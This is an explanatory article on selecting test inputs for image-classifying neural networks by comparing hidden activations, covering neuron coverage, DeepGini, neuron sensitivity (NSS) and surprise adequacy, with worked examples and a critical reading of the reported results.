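# Comparing hidden-layer activations between inputs to guide the testing of neural networks

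## Hidden activations, test inputs and the problem of knowing the right answer

A neural network's behaviour comes from numbers that training has fitted to examples, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Testing a network means searching for inputs that it gets wrong. An ordinary test looks only at the input and the final answer, but the network also computes many intermediate values, called hidden activations. Since 2017, software engineers have tried to use these in testing. They compare the activations for one input with those for another, and use the comparison to choose which inputs to test next or how to change an input until the network fails.

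### From pixels to probabilities

MNIST, the standard dataset for neural networks that read handwritten digits, holds 70,000 grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, each with a label from 0 to 9. Developers train on 60,000 of them and keep 10,000 for testing. Such a network consists of small computing units (neurons) in layers: an input layer that holds the pixels, one or more hidden layers, and an output layer with one neuron per digit. A neuron multiplies each value it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. One common function, ReLU, keeps a positive sum and turns a negative one into zero. The result passes to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

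An input's activation vector is the list of values that a chosen set of hidden neurons take for that input. Suppose that a hidden layer has four neurons and that two images of a 3 give (0, 1.2, 0.4, 0) and (0, 1.0, 0.7, 0), while an image of a 7 gives (0.9, 0, 0.5, 0). Adding up the absolute differences between corresponding values gives an activation difference of 0.5 between the two 3s and 2.2 between the first 3 and the 7. Other distance measures also turn two vectors into one number.

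Networks for images usually contain convolutional layers. In these layers, a small grid of weights, called a filter, slides across the image and computes one weighted sum at each position. The resulting grid of sums is called a feature map. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017), which presents a tool for testing self-driving models, gives the example of a 3×3 filter that fits in nine positions on a 5×5 image and so produces a 3×3 feature map. The tool treats the filter as a single neuron and replaces its feature map with the average of the map's values. Averaging discards position, so a stroke in the top left corner and the same stroke in the bottom right can give the same result.

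The output layer produces one score per class. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The class with the highest probability is the prediction.

### Labels are dear, and a new input has none

Unlabelled images cost almost nothing, but labelling them is expensive. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019) report in *DeepGini* that labelling ImageNet, a collection of millions of pictures in more than 20,000 categories, took over 49,000 workers from 167 countries about nine years. Some tasks also need experts, and even they can struggle. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, the work that started much of this literature, point out that even a security professional has trouble telling whether a file is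 malicious without running it. Most labelled images also reveal no mistake by the network. The version of LeNet-5 (a small convolutional network for digits) that Pei and colleagues tested gets 98.96% of the MNIST test images right, so a tester who picks images at random has to label nearly a hundred, on average, to find each mistake.

Software testers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of testing a program when they don't know the correct output. The problem also occurs in other software, but in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) consider it especially hard to solve for neural networks, because people build such systems to answer questions whose answers they do not already have.

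A new image may not have a right answer. A classifier of animal pictures will return the name of an animal for a photograph of a car, whereas a square-root function can reject a negative number. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) therefore defines a valid input as one to which a person can confidently assign a label from the task's domain. A valid input need not be realistic, so a heavily edited picture of a dog may look like no real dog and still be recognisable as an animal.

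### Altered copies and disagreeing models

Testers usually get around the missing label in one of two ways, one of which is older than deep learning. Someone checking a program that computes sines may not know the sine of 1.3, but does know that sin(x) must equal sin(π − x). If the program gives different results for the two, it has a bug. A rule like this about how outputs relate to each other is called a metamorphic relation. For a digit classifier, the tester rotates an existing image, called the seed, by a few degrees and expects the same prediction. In *DeepRoad* (2018), the relation for a driving model is that the steering direction should stay about the same on the same road in fine weather and in rain.

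For steering, the relation needs some slack because a car can safely take slightly different angles. Tian and colleagues accept the model's angle on an altered copy if its squared error, measured against the human label for the seed, stays below a chosen multiple of the model's average squared error on the unaltered images. The seed therefore needs a label, but its copies don't need new ones. Using blur, rain, fog, brightness changes and similar alterations, they found thousands of suspect behaviours in three models from a public self-driving competition. The images that broke the rule had an average squared error of 0.41, against 0.035 for their seeds, although a rule that picks out large errors is bound to produce such a gap. They reported failures only for alterations that should leave the right angle nearly unchanged, because after a larger change, such as a 30-degree rotation, nobody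 can say what the right angle is without looking at the picture.

Generated test images do not always keep the label of their seed. Riccio and Tonella found this when they examined five image-generating tools on three classification tasks, with 220 human assessors, even though automated checks accepted 84% of the images as valid. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) reports large differences between classes in the same dataset. Among the valid images that diffusion models (a type of image generator) produced and a classifier got wrong, over 86% in ImageNet's pizza class kept the seed's label, while nearly half in the teddy bear class lost it. If the label has changed, the classifier's apparent error may be a correct answer.

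The other way round the problem is to ask several models the same question. If one driving model steers left where the others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong. Pei and colleagues do not wait for such disagreements to turn up; their tool, DeepXplore, manufactures them. It starts from a seed that all the models put in the same class c, chooses one model at random, and changes the image in small steps, each time in the direction that most increases a target value. With three models, of which the third is the chosen one, the target is

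F₁(x)[c] + F₂(x)[c] − λ₁ · F₃(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

F₁(x)[c] is the probability that model 1 gives to class c for image x, and likewise for the other models. Raising the target keeps the first two models at their old answer and pushes the third away from it. The last term, fₙ(x), is the value of a hidden neuron that no test has yet activated, and the two λs set the balance between the aims. Constraints keep the changes plausible, for example by letting the tool only brighten or darken the whole image. From 2,000 MNIST seeds, the tool found between 827 and 1,968 inputs with conflicting predictions, depending on the network. In one driving case, a model correctly steered left but steered right, into a guardrail, when the same scene was slightly darker.

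Testing by disagreement needs at least two models for the task, does not show which of them is wrong, and misses any mistake that all of them make. Pei and colleagues think shared mistakes are unlikely because most networks come from separate developers, but this is less reassuring when the developers all trained on the same data. Disagreements are also hard to find between very similar models. When the training sets of two small digit-recognition networks differed by a single image, DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps, whereas with a difference of 10,000 images it needed 257 steps on average.

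### Coverage, fault detection and selection from outputs

The neuron term in DeepXplore's target comes from an analogy with ordinary software, where testers measure what share of the code a set of tests has run. For networks that figure is useless. Ten random inputs were enough to run every line of code behind each of the fifteen networks that Pei and colleagues examined, yet they never activated more than 34% of the neurons. Neuron coverage counts the neurons instead. For a set of tests T and a threshold t it is

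(number of neurons whose value exceeds t for at least one input in T) ÷ (number of all neurons)

The formula in the paper has "for all" where this one has "at least one", but the surrounding explanation makes it clear that "at least one" is intended. If an image drives five of eight neurons above the threshold, its coverage is 62.5%. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. Pei and colleagues used 0 in some experiments and, after rescaling each layer's values to run from 0 to 1, 0.75 in others. Tian and colleagues used 0.2.

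Later coverage measures were finer. In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) record each neuron's lowest and highest values over the training data, divide that range into equal sections, and count how many sections the tests reach. They count values outside the range separately, as corner cases. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) review 89 papers that use such measures to generate tests, select them or judge whether a test set is sufficient. They list the link between coverage and the actual aims of testing among the open problems.

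A more direct measure of a selection method is its fault detection rate, the share of the selected inputs that the model gets wrong. If a tester selects and labels 100 images and finds that the model misclassified 20 of them, the rate is 20%. Random selection will on average match the model's ordinary error rate, which is about 1% for LeNet-5 on MNIST, so a useful method has to exceed that.

The cheapest way to try is output-based selection, which ignores the hidden layers and ranks inputs by the final probabilities alone. DeepGini is the best example to keep in mind. For a test t with class probabilities p₁ to p_N its score is

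ξ(t) = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²)

If two class labels are drawn independently using the class probabilities, the score ξ is the chance that they differ. It is highest when all classes are equally probable and zero when one class has probability 1. Feng and colleagues illustrate it with four tests and three classes.

| Test | Probabilities | Score ξ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.34 |
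| C | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.54 |
| D | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.64 |

The tester labels D first, then A, C and B. This method needs only one run of the model per input and a sort. But if the model gives a probability of 0.99 to the wrong class, the input scores about 0.02 and is ranked at the bottom. Hidden activations might help with such confident mistakes, because two inputs can have nearly the same final probabilities but quite different activation vectors.

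### What two images of the same digit have in common

The whole subject builds on an observation from a small experiment in DeepXplore. Pei and colleagues ran LeNet-5 on 200 random pairs of MNIST images, 100 showing the same digit and 100 showing different digits. They counted 268 neurons in the network, which makes sense only if each filter counts as one neuron, since a single feature map of a 28-by-28 image can hold several hundred values. Images in both groups activated about 84 neurons on average, but same-digit pairs had an average of 74.2 active neurons in common, compared with 45.9 for different-digit pairs.

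Two images of the same digit shared about 88% of their active neurons, and two images of different digits shared about 55%. If each image activated 84 neurons at random, a pair would share only about 26 of them, or 31%, so even a 4 and an 8 have much more in common than expected by chance. Presumably many neurons respond to pen strokes of any kind. The class of an image also clearly affects which neurons are active.

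We should expect some such mark in a network that classifies 99% of its images correctly, because the later layers have to separate the digits somehow. Pei and colleagues take the result as confirmation that neuron coverage estimates how many of the network's learned "rules" a test set has exercised. The results don't support that conclusion. They are averages without any spread, from one small network and one easy dataset, and they record whether a neuron was active but not how strongly. Above all, the experiment sorted pairs by their true labels and did not examine mistakes. The results make it plausible that an image of a 4 with the activations of a 9 is at risk of being misclassified, but the experiment did not test this.

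A tester has to choose what to compare an input's activations with. One option is an altered copy of the same input. If the picture has hardly changed but the activations have changed a lot, the prediction may be fragile, meaning that a change that should not matter could flip it. Comparison with the training data can show that an input is unlike anything the network learned from. The tester can also compare an input with earlier tests, and one that only repeats the activations of a previous input is probably not worth labelling. Finally, the tester can use an input of another class as a target, for example by altering a picture of a 4 so that its activations move towards those of a 9 while the picture is still plainly a 4.

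## Comparing an input with a slightly altered copy of itself

A comparison with an altered copy needs no training data, no earlier tests and no label. Metamorphic testing already runs the model on such pairs, an input and its copy, but it registers only whether the prediction changed, and the hidden layers give a finer reading. If N(x) is the value of a hidden neuron on an input x, and N(x′) is its value on the altered copy x′, the neuron's sensitivity to the pair is

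|N(x) − N(x′)|

Adding this up over many neurons gives an activation difference for the pair. A large total is meant to identify an input the model is likely to get wrong.

### A measure from research on attacks

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, introduced the measure for a different purpose. They wanted to understand adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has changed so slightly that a person sees no difference, although the model's answer changes. A robust network, they reasoned, should represent the clean image and the attacked one in much the same way in its hidden layers, so the neurons where the two drift apart are the ones to examine. For a neuron m and N pairs of images, their formula is

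σ(m) = (1/N) · Σ over pairs of [ ‖F_m(x) − F_m(x′)‖₁ ÷ dim F_m(x) ]

Here a "neuron" is a whole feature map, F_m(x) is the grid of values in that map, and dim is the number of cells in the grid. The double bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding cells. Averaging the result over many inputs gives each neuron a single sensitivity value. They call the k neurons with the highest values in each layer "sensitive" and report that these neurons contribute most to the wrong answers under attack. They also found lower sensitivities in networks trained on attacked images.

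Test selection instead sums the changes over neurons for one input, so the result describes that input. It also uses different pairs, such as an input and a copy rotated by ten degrees. A successful attack changes the model's answer, so some hidden values must have changed enough to cause that. A rotation may leave the answer unchanged, so experiments are needed to show whether the hidden change is related to the model's mistakes.

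### How to add up the differences

Summing the changes in activation gives larger layers more weight. For a 32-by-32 colour image, the first layer of ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, produces 16,384 values, and its last layer before the classification step produces 4,096. If every value changes by 0.1, the changes add up to about 1,638 in the first layer and about 410 in the last. Dividing each layer's sum by its number of values removes this imbalance. A tester who uses a single layer can use either the sum or the average, because the division reduces every input's total by the same factor and so doesn't change the ranking.

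Differences of scale are harder to deal with. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and any bias by ten, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten, makes the neuron ten times as sensitive without changing the network's output for any input. A raw activation difference therefore depends partly on how training happened to scale the weights. Dividing each neuron's difference by the range of its activations over the training data corrects for this, but also magnifies trivial changes in neurons that hardly vary.

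In convolutional layers, the result depends on whether the feature maps are averaged before or after they are compared. Suppose a pen stroke produces a 1 in one cell of a 3×3 feature map and zeros in the rest, and a small shift of the image moves the 1 to the next cell. Averaging each map first, as Tian and colleagues' tool does, gives 1/9 for both images and a difference of zero. Comparing the maps cell by cell, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues do, gives a difference of 1 in two cells, or 2/9 on average. The cell-by-cell method therefore registers the shift even if the rest of the network responds to both images in the same way.

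### Equal hidden changes, different outcomes

A model with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show what the total can miss. Let

h₁ = max(0, 4·x₁ − 2) and h₂ = max(0, 4·x₂ − 2)

The model answers A if h₁ exceeds h₂ and B otherwise. The alteration is the same for every input and adds 0.1 to x₁.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁, h₂ before | Answer | h₁, h₂ after | Answer | Hidden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
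| (0.2, 0.9) | 0, 1.6 | B | 0, 1.6 | B | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.75) | 0.8, 1.0 | B | 1.2, 1.0 | A | 0.4 |
| (0.9, 0.6) | 1.6, 0.4 | A | 2.0, 0.4 | A | 0.4 |

For (0.2, 0.9), the first neuron stays at zero because its weighted sum is negative both before and after the change. The other two inputs have the same hidden-layer change, a rise of 0.4 in h₁, but only (0.7, 0.75) gets a new answer. Its h₁ starts 0.2 below h₂, so the rise reverses their order. For (0.9, 0.6), h₁ is already 1.2 above h₂, so the rise only widens the gap.

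A smaller change in the hidden values can also be the one that changes the answer. The input (0.45, 0.51) has hidden values of 0 and 0.04, which give the answer B. The alteration raises h₁ to 0.2, and the answer becomes A. This hidden change of 0.2 is half that of (0.9, 0.6), so a ranking by hidden change would put (0.9, 0.6) first even though its answer stays the same.

The direction of the change also matters. If the alteration adds 0.1 to both x₁ and x₂, as brightening a whole picture would, the hidden values for (0.7, 0.75) go from 0.8 and 1.0 to 1.2 and 1.4. The total change doubles to 0.8, but the answer stays B because the difference between the two values is still 0.2.

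The same holds for any network whose final layer takes weighted sums of the last hidden values. The lead of class A over class B is then

Σ vᵢ·hᵢ (plus a constant)

where vᵢ is the weight from neuron i to class A minus its weight to class B. An alteration shifts this lead by Σ vᵢ·Δhᵢ, with Δhᵢ for the change in hᵢ, and the order of the two classes reverses only if the shift cancels the original lead. Neuron sensitivity keeps the sizes of the Δhᵢ. It drops their signs, the weights vᵢ and the lead itself. The size of a hidden change is therefore not a measure of the distance to the decision boundary, the line in the space of inputs where the answer switches.

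A fragile decision can also be correct. If the right answer for (0.7, 0.75) is B, the model gets it right, and a tester who selects and labels that input finds no error. Conversely, the model may be wrong on (0.2, 0.9), where no small change to x₁ would alter its decision. Sensitivity and mistakes could still be linked in real networks, if mistakes tend to occur where hidden values are unstable. This is an empirical claim, which *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* sets out to support.

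### Neuron sensitivity as a selection method

*Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called NSS. The journal version, *Neuron Sensitivity-Guided Test Case Selection* (2024), describes a simpler, earlier attempt that failed, which applied DeepGini's formula directly to hidden values. On MNIST with LeNet-1, a very small convolutional network, 18.6% of the top 5% of inputs were errors, compared with 21.3% for random selection. The formula is meant for a set of class probabilities, which hidden values are not. NSS instead compares each hidden value with its counterpart on an altered copy of the input, in the following steps.

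1. Draw a random tenth of the unlabelled candidates. Give each one a randomly chosen alteration, such as a rotation or a blur, and run the model on both versions.
2. For each neuron, add up the absolute differences over all these pairs. Keep the 10% of neurons with the highest totals.
3. Alter every candidate in the full set, again at random, and run both versions. The candidate's score is the sum of |Nᵢ(x) − Nᵢ(x′)| over the neurons kept in step 2.
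4. Sort the candidates by score, and label those at the top.

The main experiments use neurons only from the last layer before the classification step, which avoids combining layers of different sizes. Because the formulas use raw differences, neurons with large values still count more and are more likely to be kept in step 2.

Step 2 saves time, but the resulting score finds fewer errors. When Huang and colleagues selected 20% of the candidates, scoring with all the neurons of that layer found more errors than scoring with the top tenth for every network and dataset they tried, by between 0.2 and 6 percentage points. On MNIST with LeNet-1, the rates were 59.3% with all the neurons and 53.3% with the top tenth. For the same network, they report that NSS took about 42 seconds, compared with 383 seconds with every neuron. Step 2 picked almost the same neurons in each of five repeats.

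They interpret the score by taking a neuron's steadiness as evidence of knowledge. When altering an input leaves its hidden values unchanged, they conclude that the model knows enough about that input and that labelling it is not worthwhile. Some such cases have a simpler explanation, as the two-neuron model shows. A ReLU neuron can stay at zero just because the alteration was too small to switch it on.

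### Results on altered images

Huang and colleagues used four datasets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). They tested two networks on each dataset, giving eight dataset-network pairs. To produce candidates, they altered every test image once, using an operation picked at random from shift, rotation, scaling, shear, contrast, brightness and blur. The strength of each operation also varied. Rotations, for example, ranged from 5 to 25 degrees. Each altered image kept the label of its original.

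The networks were less accurate than usual. LeNet-1 scored 89.5% on the ordinary MNIST test images and LeNet-5 scored 91.8%, well below the LeNet-5 in DeepXplore. Huang and colleagues say they stopped training early on purpose because a well-trained network makes too few mistakes for a comparison of selection methods. Stopping early does make the methods easier to compare, but mistakes that a little more training would remove may not resemble the ones left in a fully trained model.

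The table shows the fault detection rate when each method selects 5% of the candidates. The journal version added several competing methods, and the fourth column shows the best result from any method other than NSS.

| Dataset and network | NSS | DeepGini | Best competitor | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 81.8% | 61.8% | 64.7% | 21.3% |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 81.8% | 58.2% | 60.2% | 18.8% |
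| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-1 | 70.2% | 57.8% | 58.2% | 31.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-20 | 89.4% | 55.0% | 70.3% | 26.3% |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 52.7% | 53.2% | 60.1% | 28.8% |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 77.3% | 53.0% | 59.7% | 16.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 68.6% | 60.2% | 62.5% | 30.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 71.4% | 50.4% | 60.8% | 28.8% |

If a tester selects 5% of 10,000 MNIST candidates, or 500 images, LeNet-1 would misclassify about 409 of those chosen by NSS, about 309 of those chosen by DeepGini and about 107 of those chosen at random. NSS achieves this large gain with one extra run of the model per image.

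The exception is SVHN with LeNet-5, where DeepGini was half a point ahead of NSS and three of the competitors added in the journal version did better still. The best of them, PRIMA, slightly changes both the input and the model and learns to rank inputs from how the predictions respond. Like NSS, it uses altered copies, but it relies on the output. On SVHN with the larger network, VGG-16, the lead depended on how many images the tester could label. With 5% of the images labelled, NSS was far ahead, but with 20% it found 43.3% errors, while a simple ranking by the model's highest class probability found 52.1%.

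The choice of layer made little difference in the LeNets but a large one in the deeper networks. With 20% of the candidates selected, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 went from 30.25% when the neurons came from the earliest layer tested to 54.85% when they came from the last. Random selection gave 28.9%, so using the early layer's sensitivity was only slightly better. VGG-16 on SVHN improved from 21.17% to 45.76%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to early layers representing local detail and late layers representing what the image shows. The feature-map example suggests that position also plays a part, because a shift or rotation moves the picture and so changes many cells in an early layer, whether or not the network's decision is close to changing.

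NSS also found a wider variety of mistakes. A fault type here is a pair of classes, such as a 4 classified as a 9, so ten classes allow 90 types. As the share of selected images grew from 1% to 20%, NSS covered fault types faster than random selection for all eight combinations of dataset and model, although the margin was tiny for Fashion-MNIST with ResNet-20. DeepGini did worse than random selection in two cases. The benefit for retraining was smaller. Adding 5% of the candidates to the training data raised LeNet-1's accuracy on MNIST by 9.01 points with NSS, 7.54 with DeepGini and 7.09 with random selection. Most of the gain thus came from training an unfinished network further on altered images, regardless of how they were selected.

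Two other results in the journal version look stronger than they are. Huang and colleagues sorted the candidates by score, divided them into ten groups and correlated each group's average score with the model's accuracy on it. The correlations ranged from −0.921 to −0.993. But averages over ten groups hide nearly all the scatter between individual images. If accuracy fell evenly from 75% in the lowest group to 66% in the highest, and the scores rose evenly, the correlation would be −1, even though the score would be little help in picking out errors.

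The other result is reported in APFD, a measure that is high when errors come early in the ranking and about 50% for a random order. NSS reached 99.18% on MNIST with LeNet-1. If each misclassified image counts as one fault, the highest possible APFD is 1 minus half the share of errors among the candidates. With 21.3% errors, a perfect ranking would get only 89.35%. The APFD figures must therefore come from other candidates, a better-trained network or a different way of counting, so they cannot be used to confirm the fault detection rates in the table.

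### Fragile decisions or damaged pictures?

The candidates in these experiments were already altered images, and some alterations caused far more errors than others. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 misclassified 66.3% of images with a fixed mild blur and 14.8% of shifted images. A score that only detected blur would therefore find many errors in a mixed set without showing which decisions are fragile.

The NSS score could partly reflect the first alteration. In a ReLU network without added constants, multiplying every pixel by 1.5 multiplies every hidden value by 1.5. The difference between such an image and its rotated copy also grows by half, and so does the score, although the prediction stays the same. Real networks usually have added constants, so this holds only approximately, but the example shows how a candidate's contrast can affect its score. The second alteration also adds noise, because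 NSS draws it at random for each candidate. An image that happens to get a strong blur can outrank an identical image that gets a slight rotation.

Huang and colleagues ran a control on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20 to check whether their method favoured certain alterations. In each set, they gave all candidates the same alteration at the same strength, then used NSS to select from them.

| Alteration of all candidates | Errors among the top 5% by NSS | Errors at random |
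|---|---|---|
| Shift | 52.0% | 14.8% |
| Rotation, 10 degrees | 44.8% | 29.4% |
| Scaling to 0.8 | 64.4% | 21.7% |
| Shear | 51.2% | 35.4% |
| Contrast | 48.4% | 17.1% |
| Brightness | 65.2% | 26.7% |
| Blur | 81.4% | 66.3% |

This answers the simplest form of the worry. All the images within a set are altered equally strongly, yet NSS still finds errors at a higher rate than chance does. For shifted images, the rate is three and a half times as high. The score must therefore contain some information about how the model handles each image.

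It is less clear how much of the headline result this explains. The random rates average about 30% across the seven sets, close to the 28.8% for the mixed set, so the two experiments are about equally difficult overall. The NSS rates average 58% across the seven sets, but NSS reached 71.4% on the mixed set. The 13-point gap plausibly arises because NSS can also gain in a mixed set by choosing more images with the harmful alterations. This estimate is rough because the strengths of the alterations differ between the two experiments. Choosing more of those images is legitimate, since a tester who wants errors may be glad to get blurred pictures, but a blur detector might find those too with much less computation.

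The control also compares NSS only with random selection. DeepGini found 50.4% errors in the mixed set, where it too could benefit from the differences between alterations. Without DeepGini's rates for the seven separate sets, it is unclear whether NSS would still find more errors when neither method can use those differences. A fair test would run both methods on each set, for more than one network, and include a baseline that ranks candidates by how much the pixels change between the two copies.

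Huang and colleagues give another explanation for the lead over DeepGini, which is that NSS catches confident mistakes that output-based selection misses. Their example is a backdoor, a pattern that an attacker has trained the model to react to, so that any picture containing it gets the attacker's chosen label with high confidence. But their candidates contained no backdoored images, and they left out adversarial images because they consider them unrepresentative of real data. To support the explanation, they would have to show that the errors NSS found and DeepGini missed had high predicted probabilities, which a difference in the overall rate does not show.

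### Few outside checks

Independent replications of NSS are hard to find, and two large comparisons from 2026 do not include it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, compare 15 ways of selecting tests, with neuron coverage and surprise among them but not neuron sensitivity. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, cite NSS without running it. (The NNS in their results is another method, which takes account of the model's uncertainty about neighbouring inputs.)

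In the NSS experiments on MNIST with LeNet-1, a form of surprise that measures how far an input's activations lie from those of the training data did hardly better than chance, with 22.2% errors against 21.3% for random selection. Liu and colleagues found the same method almost level with DeepGini on that dataset and network. They scored each ranking by how closely its running count of errors followed that of a perfect ranking, which would score 1. Distance-based surprise scored 0.979, DeepGini 0.983 and a random order 0.513. The conditions were quite different, since their LeNet-1 was 98.87% accurate and their images were unaltered, but the gap is large enough to make one wonder whether every competitor ran at its best in the NSS experiments.

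EffiMAP, one of the methods that Liu and colleagues tested, perturbs both the input and the model and ranks inputs by how much the predictions change. On unaltered images, it scored lower than DeepGini for all ten combinations of image dataset and network, and the gap was sometimes large. On MNIST with LeNet-5, for example, EffiMAP scored 0.753 and DeepGini scored 0.985. On images altered by adversarial attacks, the two were about equal, with averages of 0.898 and 0.895. EffiMAP uses outputs, so its lower scores on unaltered images do not refute a method that uses hidden values. They do show that, at least on clean images and well-trained networks, a strong reaction to small changes is not by itself a better sign of error than probabilities spread across several classes. Those are also the conditions where testing NSS matters most.

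Images that differ from the training data for natural reasons, such as a new camera or a new place, would be another good test, because a high score could not come from an alteration the experimenters had applied. Few papers in this literature use such images. Of the 26 papers on test selection that Zhang, Wang and colleagues surveyed, eight used artificially corrupted inputs and eleven used adversarial ones, but only two used natural changes. Huang and colleagues concede that their alterations may not match what a model receives in use, and call for experiments on real unseen images.

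## Comparing an input with the training data

A tester needs activation vectors from the training data to judge whether an input resembles what the model learned from, because an altered copy of the input shows only how the model's hidden values respond to the change. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) proposed scores, called surprise adequacy, for comparing an input's activation vector with those from the training data. They expect a network to make more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, so they look for inputs whose activation vectors are unlike those of the training data.

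The tester first runs the model on every training input and stores the activation vectors from one or more hidden layers. The tester then runs the model on a new input and compares its vector with those of the training inputs that the model assigned to the same class. Comparing within a class helps because an image may, for example, be ordinary among digits in general but unusual for an 8. The new input needs no label because the model's prediction determines the class.

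Comparing an input with the training data for its predicted class can miss mistakes. If an image of a 4 produces the activations of a typical 9, the model predicts 9, the tester compares the image with the 9s, and the surprise score is low. Surprise can reveal a mistake only when the input has unusual activations for the class the model wrongly predicted.

### The likelihood version

Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) measures how densely the training vectors lie around the new one. It uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every training vector and averages the heights of all the curves at the new vector. With α(x) for the activation vector of x, and n training inputs x₁ to xₙ in the predicted class, the formulas are

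density(x) = (1/n) · Σ K(α(x) − α(xᵢ))

LSA(x) = −log density(x)

K is the bell curve, and a setting called the bandwidth fixes its width. The minus sign makes the score high where training vectors are rare.

Suppose a single neuron has training values of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2, and the bandwidth is 0.2. A new value of 1.1 lies among them and has a density of 1.58, which gives a score of −0.46. A new value of 1.8 has a density of 0.0076 and a score of 4.87. Doubling the bandwidth to 0.4 widens the curves and lowers the second score to 1.72, although neither the model nor the input has changed.

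This version assumes that there are enough training vectors to show where ordinary inputs lie, which is hard to satisfy when each vector has hundreds of values. Kim and colleagues could not compute it for all neurons at once because of rounding errors, so they used one layer at a time. They also dropped neurons whose values hardly varied over the training data. An advantage of the method is that it also works for models without classes, such as one that predicts steering angles, where the tester compares the input with the whole training set.

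### The distance version

Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) needs no density estimate, but it does need classes. It has three steps.

1. Among the training inputs that the model puts in the predicted class of x, find the one whose activation vector is nearest to that of x. Call it x_a, and the distance between the two vectors dist_a.
2. Among the training inputs that the model puts in any other class, find the one whose vector is nearest to that of x_a. Call the distance between these two vectors dist_b.
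3. Divide the first distance by the second: DSA(x) = dist_a ÷ dist_b.

The distances are Euclidean (straight-line). In the original paper, the second distance is measured from the training input x_a. Some later descriptions differ because Ouyang, Sanz Marco and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Case Data Description and Detection*, deliberately changed the formula to measure both distances from the new input x.

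Suppose that the nearest training vector of the predicted class is (0.4, 1.4), and that the nearest vector to it from another class is (1.4, 0.6). The distance between these two training vectors is √(1.0² + 0.8²), or 1.28. A test vector (0.9, 1.0) is √(0.5² + 0.4²), or 0.64, from the first training vector, so its score is 0.64/1.28, or 0.50. The table adds two more test vectors and shows the effect of the changed formula, assuming that (1.4, 0.6) is also the nearest other-class vector to each test vector.

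| Test vector | Distance to (0.4, 1.4) | Original DSA | Both distances from the test vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 1.0) | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| (0.1, 1.5) | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| (0.0, 1.9) | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

The vector (0.9, 1.0) lies halfway between the two classes, while (0.0, 1.9) lies on the far side of its own class, yet the original formula gives them the same score. Kim and colleagues present DSA as a measure of how close an input is to a class boundary, but the formula does not account for the direction in which the input has moved away from its class. Measuring both distances from the test vector gives the two inputs different scores.

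The change helped a little. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well each formula separated the images that a digit classifier got wrong from those it got right. They report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen misclassified image scores higher than a randomly chosen correctly classified one; guessing would give 0.5. With the last layer they used, the AUC rose from 0.976 to 0.983. Replacing each single neighbour with the average of its 20 nearest neighbours raised it to 0.997. A single neighbour is a risky reference point because one badly written training digit can make an equally bad test digit look familiar.

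### The Mahalanobis version

Both versions above compare each new input with a large store of vectors. Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, replaced the store with a summary. For each class c, they compute the mean activation vector μ and the covariance matrix S, which records how much each neuron varies and which neurons rise and fall together. The score is the Mahalanobis distance:

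MDSA(x) = √[(α(x) − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (α(x) − μ)]

With one neuron, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several neurons, it also accounts for the correlations between them. Suppose two neurons both have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, with a correlation of 0.9. The vectors (1.2, 1.2) and (1.2, 0.8) are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but the first has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.03 and the second 4.47, because these neurons rarely move in opposite directions.

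The summary treats each class as one cloud around a centre. If some people write 7 with a crossbar and others without, the training vectors may form two clouds, and the mean may fall in the empty space between them. A strange input there would get a low score. The likelihood version would give it a higher score if its bandwidth was small enough.

On images from the car maker Hyundai, the loss of detail hardly changed how the scores ranked. Scores from the Mahalanobis and likelihood versions had rank correlations above 0.98 for every type of object. The Mahalanobis version processed 54,980 pixels per second, compared with 249 for the likelihood version.

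### Surprise coverage and invalid inputs

Each of these scores describes one input. To describe a whole test set, Kim, Feldt and Yoo divide the range of scores from 0 to an upper bound U into n equal bins. Surprise coverage is

(number of bins that contain the score of at least one test) ÷ n

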